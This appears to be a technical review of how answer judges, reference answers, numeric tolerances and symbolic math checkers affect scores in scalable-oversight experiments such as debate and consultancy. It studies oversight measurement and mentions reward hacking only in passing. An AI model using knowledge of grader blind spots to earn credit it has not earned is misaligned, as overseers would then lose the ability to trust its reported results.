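# Judging whether free-form answers match a reference when measuring AI oversight

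## What an oversight experiment measures and where the answer judge comes in

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot reliably check. For example, a patient who asks a chatbot for medical advice usually cannot tell whether the advice is good, though a doctor could. As AI systems improve, more people end up in the patient's position on more subjects. Researchers have proposed several methods to help supervisors. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, and the supervisor may question it. An oversight experiment tests a method by comparing how often the supervisor gets the right answer with and without it.

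The supervisor in such an experiment is the overseer, which can be a person, a model, or a team of both. Papers on debate usually call the overseer "the judge", which can be confusing because many of these experiments also have an answer judge. The answer judge is the script, symbolic checker, classifier or language model that decides whether an answer agrees with the stored correct one. The conditions that an experiment compares (debate, consultancy, no help) are its arms.

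### Questions with known answers

Researchers can count right answers only if somebody already has them, but oversight research concerns questions that the supervisor cannot check. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a workaround she called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group works with the model and tries to reproduce the judgements of the more capable group, which takes no part until the results are assessed. The non-experts have to supervise a model that is better at the task than they are, as everyone may have to later, but the experts can catch their mistakes.

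Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned this into an experiment, and one of their simplifications matters a great deal for scoring. They dropped the experts and used the answer keys of existing test sets. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering four-option questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, for which they had only five minutes. Alone, they averaged 57.2% on MMLU and 48.6% on QuALITY. The model's best results were 65.6% and 66.9%. People and model together reached 75.4% and 76.8%. (Each figure for people rests on four participants. The researchers left out a fifth in each group who, unaided, beat the model's best result and so was no longer the lower slice of the sandwich.)

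Scoring took no judgement at all. The participant ticked an option, and the software compared it with the key.

The resulting percentage is harder to interpret. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with 192 participants and two-option questions in law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Assisted participants scored 71%, below the 75% that the model scored alone. The paper also reanalysed the earlier data and found that on MMLU, participants did worse on questions where they talked to the model for more than one turn. Part of the original gain may therefore come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that an overseer who believes everything the assistant says will score well as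 long as the assistant is mostly truthful, even though no oversight has taken place. They prefer to measure how much better an AI system does when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for a false one. That may well be the better measure, but it still requires someone to know which answer is true, so errors in the key can still affect it.

### What fixed options give away

Some experiments still use fixed options. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Random guessing would score 50% on such questions, which leaves little room between chance and a respectable result.

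The options in a multiple-choice question can also give away the answer. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, includes an example whose options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A test-taker who has not seen the question can correctly pick the soda can as the odd one out. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the options alone, without the questions. The model scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 83% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They also compared results from the same model's multiple-choice and free-form answers on hard competition maths. The two agreed only weakly, and in 85% of the disagreements the model was marked right on multiple choice and wrong on its free-form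 answer.

These shortcuts were available to the models, but that does not prove that models, let alone people, use them. However, *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) found across 15 test sets and 27 models that large models tended to score clearly higher when they could reason after seeing the options than when they answered in free text. Participants in the sandwiching experiment also reported that it helped to ask the assistant about each option as a separate true-or-false question. This tactic is sensible, but overseers outside an experiment don't have a short list guaranteed to contain the right answer.

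A compromise is to hide the options until the end. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, did this with AI agents that answer questions about videos. With the options hidden until the last step, the agents scored within four percentage points of their ordinary multiple-choice results, while scores for free-form answers were mostly much lower. So some of the gap between the two formats arises at the final step, where choosing an answer is easier than composing one, rather than from guesswork during the search for an answer. Some of it may also come from the marking.

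### Exact checks

A program can check answers to some tasks without a list of options. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use two such tasks in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A stronger model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it in the debate arm, and a weaker model, the overseer, declares it correct or incorrect. The first task consists of 976 programming-contest problems, where hidden tests run on the code determine whether a solution is actually correct. The second consists of 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule and draw the resulting grid. An answer is correct only if it matches the hidden grid exactly.

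The researchers reported macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for identifying correct solutions and one for identifying wrong ones. They used it instead of plain accuracy because accuracy rewards an overseer that returns the same verdict every time. Debate beat consultancy on macro-F1 for three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, by 7 to 16 points depending on the pairing and the prompt. The other two pairings showed no detectable difference.

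They deliberately left out maths problems with a final answer. In one pilot debate, the proposer answered 300 and the critic endorsed the derivation, but the official answer was different. In another, the final number was right, but the critic had accepted the step on which the proof depended without properly checking it. A label for the final answer does not capture this second failure. Such labels are still suitable if the overseer's task is to decide whether the final answer is correct, but not if the experiment is meant to show that overseers check reasoning.

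### Free-form answers and two ways to score them

Most questions have neither options nor an exact test. For these, the experimenter stores one correct answer, the reference answer, and asks the answer judge whether a response matches it. In Chandak and colleagues' notation, a question Q has a set of correct answers A_Q, which is often very large because the same answer can be written in many ways, such as "one half", 0.5 and 2/4. The experimenter wants to know whether the response R is in A_Q, but the answer judge decides only whether R is equivalent to the reference answer a, given Q.

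One example is a mechanics problem from PHYBench, a physics test set, given in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Three identical balls touch one another on a smooth surface, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball rests on top. Each ball weighs P. The task is to find the tension in the rope, and the reference answer is (√6/18)P.

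In answer scoring, the overseer works on the problem with the AI system's help and submits its own final answer, which the answer judge marks. Suppose the overseer submits P/(3√6). This is correct, because multiplying top and bottom by √6 gives the reference expression, but PHYBench's own script gave it zero when a model produced it. Rejecting a correct answer is a false mismatch. Accepting a wrong answer is a false match. This would happen if the overseer mistakenly wrote P/(6√3), which is about 0.096P rather than about 0.136P, and the answer judge accepted it because its digits resemble those of the correct answer.

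Four letters describe the situation. The overseer's true accuracy, p, is the share of its answers that are in fact correct. The answer judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its false-match rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Every answer falls into one of four cells:

| Answer scoring | Answer judge accepts | Answer judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
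| Overseer's answer is correct | true match: p × s | false mismatch: p × (1 − s) |
| Overseer's answer is wrong | false match: (1 − p) × f | true mismatch: (1 − p) × (1 − f) |

The experimenter sees only the column totals and reports the total of the "accepts" column as the measured accuracy, m.

In verdict scoring, the overseer writes no answer of its own. The AI system proposes P/(3√6), and the overseer accepts or rejects it. The answer judge never looks at the overseer's work. It compares the AI system's answer with the reference and so produces a label, against which the experimenter marks the verdict:

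| Verdict scoring | Label: AI's answer correct | Label: AI's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer accepts | counts as right | counts as wrong |
| Overseer rejects | counts as wrong | counts as right |

This second table does not record whether an answer is actually correct. If the script fails to recognise P/(3√6) as a match, it labels the answer "wrong", so an overseer who does the algebra and accepts the answer loses the point, while one who rejects it on a vague suspicion gains it. If the AI system proposes P/(6√3) and the answer judge accepts it, which is a false match, an overseer who misses the mistake gets the point. When the answer judge and the overseer are wrong on the same items more often than chance would produce, they have shared errors, which look like good oversight in verdict scoring.

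In this design, p is the share of the AI system's answers that are correct, and m is the share that the answer judge accepts. The overseer's score is the share of its verdicts that agree with the labels. The same answer judge can help score the AI system and the overseer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compared final answers with references to score both a model's maths and a weaker model's verdicts on it.

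### Where a wrong mark comes from

The reference answer and the answer judge together make up the reference standard, the procedure whose result the experiment treats as the truth. A mark can be wrong because the reference answer is wrong, because the final answer was not correctly identified in the response, or because the two answers were wrongly judged to be equivalent or different. A better matching model fixes only the last kind of error.

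Faulty reference answers are common. Piercy and colleagues had people relabel LVBench, a test of long-video understanding, and corrected 20.5% of its reference answers. Exact checks can be faulty too. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the 1,140 Python tasks of BigCodeBench, mostly with language models, and flagged 646 for unclear specifications, broken tests or similar faults. One task asks for a series of dates that includes both endpoints, so January 1 to January 10 should give ten entries, but its test expects nine. Both debaters wrote ten-entry solutions and the overseer rightly endorsed them, but they failed the test. A reference can also be correct but incomplete, when a question has several distinct right answers and the dataset stores only one.

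Extraction fails when the response contains an answer but the software does not find it. This happens even with fixed options. The published scorers for two of the video test sets accept only a bare option letter, so a model that names the right option in a full sentence gets no credit. For free-form maths, the usual convention is to take the last boxed expression, so a response without a box has no final answer to compare. Some answer judges return no verdict on such inputs. A judge's coverage is the share of inputs on which it returns a verdict, and a judge can look very accurate because its coverage is low.

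The remaining step is deciding whether two answers are equivalent, which is where the rope problem went wrong. Using language models to decide does not remove the difficulty. In the video study, two language models marked the same free-form answers from one model. On the NExT-QA test, the answers scored 63.2% with the first marker and 54.0% with the second. On EgoSchema, they scored 22.6% with the first and 30.2% with the second, so neither marker is consistently stricter.

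In the physics audit, Ansari and colleagues had physicists identify the cause of 308 apparent model errors across six test sets. The physicists attributed 194 to a defective question or reference solution, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. Of the 95 grader errors, 88 came from two test sets with rule-based scripts. The total of 95 is probably too low, because the researchers had no per-question marks for two other sets and could not count grader errors there. The bigger limitation is that in the other four sets, the physicists examined only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by one model. The audit could therefore find false mismatches but not false matches, in which the grader accepts a wrong answer.

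## Deciding what counts as the same answer and writing the references

Before choosing an answer judge, the experimenter has to decide which answers it should accept, such as whether 180 is right if the reference answer is 200, or whether "Melbourne" is right if the reference names a suburb of Melbourne. These decisions affect the true accuracy p as well as the measured accuracy m, because an answer is "in fact correct" only under some rule for what counts as correct.

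### Numbers and units

The usual rule for numbers is a relative tolerance. If g is the reference answer and x is the overseer's answer, the answer judge accepts x when |x − g| ≤ b|g|, where the band b might be 1%. The band should be wide enough to accept rounding differences but narrow enough to exclude real mistakes. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) sets bands of 0.5% to 2% for different calculations in medical physics and tests them against a list of 97 mistakes that a physicist could make. In one example, forgetting a correction for distance raises the machine setting for a radiation dose by 3.0%. A 1% band rejects that answer, but the 5% band that *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) uses for its own problems would accept it.

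A relative tolerance allows no error when the reference is zero, so the environmental-science grader checks the absolute difference in that case. *TerraBench* (2026), a test on Earth-system data, uses the largest of an absolute tolerance, a relative tolerance and a per-field minimum.

Percentage tolerances also work badly for some quantities. The longitude of Lilongwe is 33.7738 degrees, and a 5% tolerance would accept an error of 1.7 degrees, or about 180 kilometres. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up set of short factual questions, gives the Lilongwe question its own acceptable range, from 33.7586 to 33.8022. Writing ranges for the numeric questions raised one model's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

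Graders also need a rule for units. Nusrat's grader converts an answer to the reference unit before comparing, but it treats the gray and the sievert as units of different quantities. Both are joules per kilogram, so a converter that checked only dimensions would accept one in place of the other. When a sign depends on convention, the environmental-science grader stores every legitimate value and accepts any of them.

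The choice of tolerance can favour one arm over another. In *WirelessBench* (2026), a test on wireless networks, tightening the tolerance to 0.1% lowered GPT-4o's score by 16.2 points but lowered the score of a system that checked its numbers with tools by only 5.6, so the gap between them grew from 16.6 points to 27.2. The same could happen in an oversight experiment if only one arm had a calculator. Loosening the tolerance can also widen a gap. In *QCBench* (2025), a chemistry test, it raised one model's score from about 33% to 66% and a weaker model's from about 17% to 43%. Experimenters should therefore fix the tolerance before they see results, then report how the comparison changes at other values.

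The tolerance is also better set in code than in a prompt. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares three tolerances in the instructions to a language model that marks other models' answers about Indian financial regulation. Changing the tolerance changed several models' ranks. One model's score fell from 98.77% when the instructions required exact numbers to 98.03% when they allowed 1%. A looser rule can't reject anything that a stricter rule accepts, so the marker must have applied its instructions inconsistently.

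### Answers that match each other but not the reference

Equality within a tolerance isn't transitive, unlike ordinary equality. A can match B and B can match C without A matching C. Suppose the tolerance is 5% of the larger number in each pair, and the answers are A = 100, B = 104 and C = 108. A and B differ by 3.8% and B and C by 3.7%, so both pairs match, but A and C differ by 7.4% and don't match. An experimenter therefore can't conclude that the overseer is right because its answer matches the AI's and the AI's matches the reference.

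Grouping answers can also make the result of a vote depend on the order in which the answers are processed. Suppose five overseers submit 100, 104, 108, 120 and 120, and a program groups them for a majority vote by comparing each answer with the first member of each existing group. If it starts with 100, it forms the groups {100, 104}, {108} and {120, 120}, and the vote is tied. If it starts with 104, then 100 and 108 both join that group, which wins three to two.

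Text has the same problem. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) groups sentences by meaning and acknowledges that the groups can depend on the order in which sentences are compared, though it reports little trouble from this in practice. For scoring, the simple solution is to compare every answer directly with the reference.

### Detail, lists, hedges and false additions

Matching need not work the same way in both directions. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) has raters judge whether an answer conveys at least the same information as the reference, so a full date passes when the reference gives only the year, but a year fails when the reference gives the full date. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, give full marks only if the two answers are equivalent in both directions. The question should determine how precise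 the answer must be. Haas and colleagues found date questions whose references were more or less precise than the question required, and corrected them.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, wrote out unusually full rules for FactForm, a grader that checks answers against both references and retrieved facts:

| Answer | FactForm's treatment |
|---|---|
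| More specific than a reference and consistent with it | Full credit |
| Less specific than every reference | The retrieved facts decide; 0.85 if they don't settle it |
| Gives only some of the items requested | The retrieved facts decide; 0.6 if they don't settle it |
| Expresses doubt, then gives one answer | Treated as that answer |
| Offers several candidates without choosing | 0.25 |
| Adds a false statement about the thing asked | Score multiplied by 0.25 |
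| Adds a false detail that the question didn't ask about | No penalty |

An experiment that reports accuracy has to turn these fractions into yes or no, and the cut-off is another decision to make in advance.

Some rule against multiple candidates is necessary, because an overseer who names two has two chances to match. Nusrat's grader rejects ranges and lists of alternatives. But human annotators judged 69% of the several-candidate answers in Feng and colleagues' test to be correct, so even a score of 0.25 was harsher than the annotators. Refusals also need a rule, and SimpleQA Verified gives them a third mark, "not attempted". If debate makes overseers more reluctant to commit, counting refusals as wrong will lower the debate arm's score, while excluding them will leave that arm with fewer and perhaps easier questions.

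It is harder to decide how to grade a correct answer that comes with a false detail. For example, one question in SimpleQA Verified asks who governed Assam between February and May 1949, and a model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he served until May 1950. When Haas and colleagues used the original grading prompt to mark each response ten times, correct answers with extra information were among those whose marks varied most. FactForm would ignore an error in a detail nobody asked about. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) told their annotators to mark the whole response wrong if any part was wrong. Their rule makes sense if the experiment tests whether the whole response is reliable. If it tests only the final answer, the rule penalises overseers who paste in the AI's long explanation, and one arm of the experiment could lose simply because its answers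 are longer.

### One reference and many correct answers

An answer judge that relies on a single reference will count valid alternatives as wrong. Sekharan and colleagues give an example from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test whose references are phrases copied from a passage. One question has three references, all variations on "a round trip through all sites in Milan". A response describing "a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" scores zero under exact matching. Having three references doesn't help much if they differ only in how many words the annotators copied.

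Feng and colleagues tested matching rules on 141 answers that people had labelled. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Accepting any answer that contains a reference reduced the rejections to 19 but also accepted two wrong answers. More flexible matching doesn't help when the reference is out of date. One dataset still lists Cleveland as the largest city in Ohio, so the correct answer, Columbus, counts as wrong. Language models scored 26 correct answers that the dataset's labels had marked wrong. Models that saw only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while those that also saw relevant facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

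This loss can differ between arms. Suppose overseers in two arms are both right 80% of the time, but valid alternatives that the reference omits make up 5% of the correct answers in the first arm and 20% in the second. If the answer judge rejects all of these, the measured accuracies are 76% and 64%, a 12-point difference between equally accurate arms. The loss is greatest for overseers who find unusual correct answers, probably by working the question out themselves instead of repeating the AI's answer. In verdict scoring, the loss falls on overseers who rightly accept an unusual answer from the AI system.

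For some tasks, a single reference makes judging worse. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked language models to find errors in news summaries. Showing the models the original article made their complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. On questions with a single answer, a reference helped. A summary can be accurate without resembling the reference, so tasks like summarization need a list of requirements or a source to check against.

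### Wrong references

Even carefully made references can also be wrong. Nusrat computes them with code that follows published protocols, and a second program agreed with the first on 60,000 items to within a tiny rounding error. But both programs followed the same written specification, so their agreement could not reveal mistakes in it. The grader rejected nine answers from the four best models. Five contained real errors, but the other four followed the official report on radiation shielding, on points that the test items misstated or left open. Faults in the references will account for a larger share of an overseer's apparent mistakes when the overseer is better.

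References written by language models can be much worse. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 GPT-4-written references for maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, and found 15 faulty. Some of the 15 had the right final answer but invalid reasoning, which matters less if only the final answer counts. The researchers rewrote the references and had finance professionals write another 160 questions with answers, which took about an hour each. Six models then answered all 200 questions, and three people labelled each of the 1,200 responses. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses that had no clear verdict.

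Five of the models then marked the responses under three conditions: with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with a human-written one. The researchers measured agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For GPT-4o, marking one response at a time, the results were:

| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Human-written reference |
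|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

When GPT-4o didn't know the answer to a question, it was barely better than chance at marking other models' answers, and giving it its own answer as a reference didn't help. It marked much better with a human-written reference. So did Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, which improved from 0.08 to 0.56 on the questions it had got wrong.

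Whether someone has checked the reference seems to matter more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five models reached an average kappa of 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had confirmed as correct, and the margins of error overlap. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. It would have been lower with the wrong reference if the models' verdicts had not sometimes contradicted the reference, a behaviour that *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies. Experimenters can therefore save effort by having a model draft the references, as long as a qualified person checks each one.

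The study probably overstates how well human references work. The annotators saw them while labelling, and on the finance questions the same team had written them. If a reference was wrong, it could mislead the annotator and the answer judge in the same way, and their shared error would count as agreement.

### Crediting answers that differ from the key

When a good system disagrees with the reference, evaluators may suspect that the reference is wrong. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a system that rewrites a solution as a series of small steps, has language models check each one, and either certifies the answer or declines to. They ran it on 185 problems from a cleaned-up subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. It certified 105 answers, of which 96 (91.4%) matched the reference. When they also credited answers that differed from the reference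 in a defensible way, all 105 counted as correct.

Their own follow-up doesn't support the perfect score. A panel of four language models voted on the nine disputed answers twice, first without knowing which answer was Theoria's and then with the labels visible. Theoria's answer won both rounds on two problems, and the key won both on one, unanimously in the second round. The panel reached no consistent verdict on the other six. On one of these, it favoured Theoria by three votes to none without labels, but favoured the key by two to one with them. Crediting Theoria with only its two clear wins gives 98 out of 105, or 93.3%, and crediting the six unclear cases as well gives 104.

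The bigger problem is that nobody re-examined the 96 answers that matched. Some may match a faulty key, and a review of just the mismatches can only raise the score. *PhysMent* (2026), a physics test, has similarly one-sided regrading rules, which can change a fail to a pass but not the reverse. Also, the Theoria panel consisted of Claude and GPT models, and Claude models did the checking in at least some of Theoria's own tests, so the panel may miss the same errors as the system.

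The second reading also can't be used to compare methods unless every method gets it. Two simpler baselines, in which a model gives each answer a confidence score, matched the key on 97 and 98 of their 105 most confident answers, slightly more than Theoria's 96, though the differences are well within chance. Neither baseline received a generous second reading. Nusrat handled disputed references better by keeping the original grading and separately reporting how the faulty items affected the results.

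### More references, fewer questions or outside facts

The oldest remedy is to store more accepted answers for each question. In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) added alternative names from knowledge bases, so that "Tim Cook" would count when the reference was "Timothy Donald Cook". On TriviaQA, this raised the average number of accepted answers from 1 to 14 and a model's score from 49.9% to 54.7%. Scores on two other tests rose by 1.5 and 0.7 points. The researchers checked 150 answers whose marking had changed from wrong to right, and judged 145 of them correct.

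Adding aliases to a reference can still introduce wrong answers. For a question about the nickname of Everton football club, the reference is "the people's club", but the expanded list includes "Everton F. C.", which is another name for the club and doesn't answer the question. A list of aliases also doesn't help when a question has several distinct answers.

SAGE-QA uses a language model to compare an answer with each human reference and keeps the best match. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 86.66 to 85.21 under exact matching on 10,000 SQuAD questions, but Claude led by 92.81 to 91.67 under the language model's graded scores. This reversal depends on partial credit. If only scores of at least 0.95 count as matches, Gemini leads again, by 89.1% to 88.4% on the published counts. The language model was not given the question, which makes it hard to tell whether an omission matters, and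 no human checked its scores.

Each additional reference also gives a wrong answer another chance to match. If a wrong answer has a 2% chance of matching any one reference, and the chances are independent, five references raise the false-match rate to 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Near-duplicate references add less risk but also less benefit.

Another option is to drop questions without a unique answer. Haas and colleagues removed ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources, which cut the set from 1,218 to 1,117. They then removed numeric questions whose sources disagreed by more than 5%, leaving 1,073. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 56.5 over the two steps. However, the results no longer cover ambiguous questions, on which oversight may be especially difficult. Selecting hard questions can also undo the benefit of cleaning. A question with a wrong reference looks hard because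 every correct answer fails, so a filter that keeps the questions models get "wrong" will tend to keep faulty ones.

Researchers can also read the rejected answers and add the valid ones to the references. This is efficient, but it favours whichever arm's answers they read. Suppose two arms each have a measured accuracy of 72%. A researcher reads only the debate arm's rejected answers and finds valid ones that make up 5% of all that arm's answers. Rescoring raises debate to 77%. The other arm gains perhaps one point, because it gains only where its overseers gave the same alternatives. Debate now appears four points better purely because the researcher read its rejected answers. To avoid this, the researcher should pool rejected answers from all arms, hide which arm each came from, and rescore everything with the new references. The pool should also include a sample of accepted answers, so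 that the researcher can find false matches too.

Finally, the answer judge can check facts beyond the reference. FactForm searches Wikipedia using only the question, so the answer under review can't influence the search, and condenses the results into a short note. A language model then compares the answer with the references and uses the note to judge the answer only if they don't match. The model relies on its own knowledge only when the answer is entirely different from the references and the note neither supports nor contradicts it.

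Feng and colleagues tested FactForm on 998 new answers, 400 of which people labelled after looking up the facts. The average of its error on correct answers and its error on wrong ones was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight other graders. That grader was a language model that gave yes-or-no verdicts using only the references. FactForm had a lower error than that grader on correct answers (0.082 compared with 0.198) but a higher one on wrong answers (0.073 compared with 0.027), partly because notes can be misleading. For example, the Beaufort number for a gale is 8, but FactForm accepted 9 because of a loosely worded note.

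FactForm also cost about four times as much per answer, and its error was no longer lower when the researchers ran it with a different language model. The yes-or-no grader was more accurate on answers that the original dataset had marked correct. Outside facts are therefore most useful when the references are old or incomplete, but Wikipedia will rarely settle the specialist questions that oversight experiments often use.

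## Normalisation scripts and symbolic math checkers

Once an experimenter has written the references and the matching rules, a program can do much of the marking. For numbers and mathematical expressions, this program is usually a rule-based judge, a script that applies hand-written rules and uses no language model. It takes little compute, anyone can read its code, and it rarely accepts a wrong answer. But it often rejects correct answers written in a form its programmers didn't expect.

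Most of the evidence about these scripts comes from reinforcement learning, where developers train a model by rewarding it for correct answers. The reward program does the same job as the answer judge in an oversight experiment, and is often the same software.

### From response to verdict

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* is a widely used open-source checker. It relies on SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and reads LaTeX, the notation in which models usually write formulas. A checker of this kind has up to six steps:

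1. Extract the final answer. The program searches the response for patterns such as a boxed expression. Math-Verify tries the most specific patterns first and, where a pattern matches several times, starts with the last match.
2. Strip formatting. The program deletes spaces, dollar signs and sizing commands, and repairs common slips in the LaTeX. This can delete too much. Math-Verify turns "10 cm" into 10, so a wrong unit can slip through unless the experimenter checks units separately.
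3. Compare strings. If the cleaned answer and the cleaned reference are identical, the program accepts and stops.
4. Parse. The program converts each string into a mathematical object, so that "12/24" becomes a division and not five characters.
5. Compare numerically. If both objects are numbers, the program accepts when they differ by less than a tolerance.
6. Test symbolically. The program subtracts one expression from the other and asks SymPy to simplify the result. If it gets zero, it accepts.

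The symbolic test would have settled the rope problem, since the difference between P/(3√6) and (√6/18)P simplifies to zero. However, failing to reach zero doesn't prove that two expressions differ, because SymPy may not find the simplification. It also won't reduce √(x²) − x to zero unless x is declared nonnegative. The question may state this, but a rule-based judge normally doesn't read the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the rules rejected a model's answer of 45° when the reference was π/4, although the two are the same angle.

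Sets, intervals and matrices need their own rules, and swapping the reference and the answer may change the result. Math-Verify accepts the interval (1, 2) as an answer when the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval. Hugging Face did this on purpose, because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise copy out the question and get credit. An experimenter who passes the two arguments in the wrong order will therefore get different marks, with no error message.

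Failures in extracting, parsing or comparing answers can change results a great deal. Hugging Face's public leaderboard of open models used to require a fixed sentence, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." A model that ended with "Concluding he has" and a boxed 5 got no credit. The old script also failed to match 0.333333 with 1/3 and could not parse "100%". Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models on 1,324 hard problems in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025). Scores rose by 4.66 points on average, but those of DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in boxes, which the old script couldn't read. The same kind of error could distort the comparison between arms of an oversight experiment if overseers in one arm paste in the AI's boxed answer and those in another type their own.

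### Five answers to follow through

If the reference is 1/2, written in LaTeX as `\frac{1}{2}`, overseers who submit 1/2, 0.5, 12/24 or "0.5." with a full stop are all correct. An overseer who submits {2, 1} when the reference is the set {1, 2} is also correct.

| Answer | Step that should accept it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Stripping formatting, or parsing | A checker set to read only LaTeX finds no answer in plain text |
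| 0.5 | Numerical comparison | A checker that only compares strings rejects it, unless it has a rule for this decimal |
| 12/24 | Numerical comparison | String comparison rejects it; numerical comparison accepts it even if the question asked for lowest terms |
| "0.5." | Stripping formatting | If the full stop survives, the parser may return an error or nothing at all |
| {2, 1} | Set comparison | String comparison rejects it; a checker that ignores order everywhere also accepts the point (2, 1) for (1, 2) |

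The set is the hardest of the five to handle with a general rule, because whether order matters depends on the question. The checker in HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution* matches `\frac{1}{2}` with 0.5 by default, but its example for sets turns on the `compare_sets` option. An experimenter who has some questions where order matters and others where it doesn't needs to set that option for each question.

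### Parse failures, timeouts and coverage

When the parser can't read "0.5.", the program may reject the answer or report that it has no verdict. A copy of the Qwen2.5 checker on Hugging Face tries three parsers and, if they all fail, continues with the unparsed string, so the failure usually ends up as an ordinary rejection. The Math-Verify wrapper in CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* instead returns a separate error status when it can't parse either the answer or the reference. This is more useful because the experimenter can count these cases and have a person look at them.

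Timeouts are the other common reason for a missing verdict. Simplifying a complicated expression can take a very long time, so most checkers need a time limit. By default, CAMEL-AI's *Camel.verifiers.math verifier* sets it at 30 seconds, while a related script hosted by Imperial College London has it switched off. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared five checkers for their own training and dropped one, PRIME, because it occasionally stalled. A time limit prevents stalling, but it can make the verdict depend on how busy the computer is.

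Coverage matters because a result can change a lot depending on how answers without a verdict are counted. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five models attempt 500 maths problems each, and kept the 2,331 attempts that had an extractable answer. Of these, 99 were wrong, an error rate of 4.2%. Counting the other 169 attempts as wrong would have raised the error rate to 10.7%. Leaving them out is reasonable for a study of how to filter answers, but an oversight experiment that did so would not penalise its overseers for failing to give an extractable answer.

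Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, tested how well a model identifies its own wrong answers, which is a form of verdict scoring. They reported excluding 1,682 of 63,876 records because these were truncated, ended in an error or had no parseable reference. They acknowledge that their matching rule for the MATH problems misses some equivalent forms, so some labels may be wrong.

### Testing checkers with rewritten answers

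An experimenter can find many of these faults without labelling any answers, by rewriting a reference answer in a way that can't change its meaning and running the checker on both versions. Any rejection is certain to be a false mismatch. The same method reveals false matches when the rewrite does change the meaning, for example by adding one to a number.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, did this with 43 rewriting rules and 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,000 were synthetic. The test produced 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Two were configurations of Math-Verify, one reading LaTeX and the other only plain expressions. The third compares normalised strings, and the fourth tries string, numerical and symbolic comparison in turn. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is claimed to handle, but the last column of the table, calculated from the published counts,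 includes every rewrite that preserves meaning.

| Checker | Accepted, of the kinds it claims to handle | Coverage | Accepted, of all 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 87% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 42% |

The checkers' scores, which range from 53.8% to 95.2%, rest on different subsets, although Xin describes them as a spread on identical inputs. The string normaliser leads only because its score leaves out sets and unreduced fractions like 12/24, all of which it rejects. On the full collection it ties with the cascade. The cascade returned no verdict on 12.7% of the correct rewrites, including all the sets and unreduced fractions, but accepted all the others.

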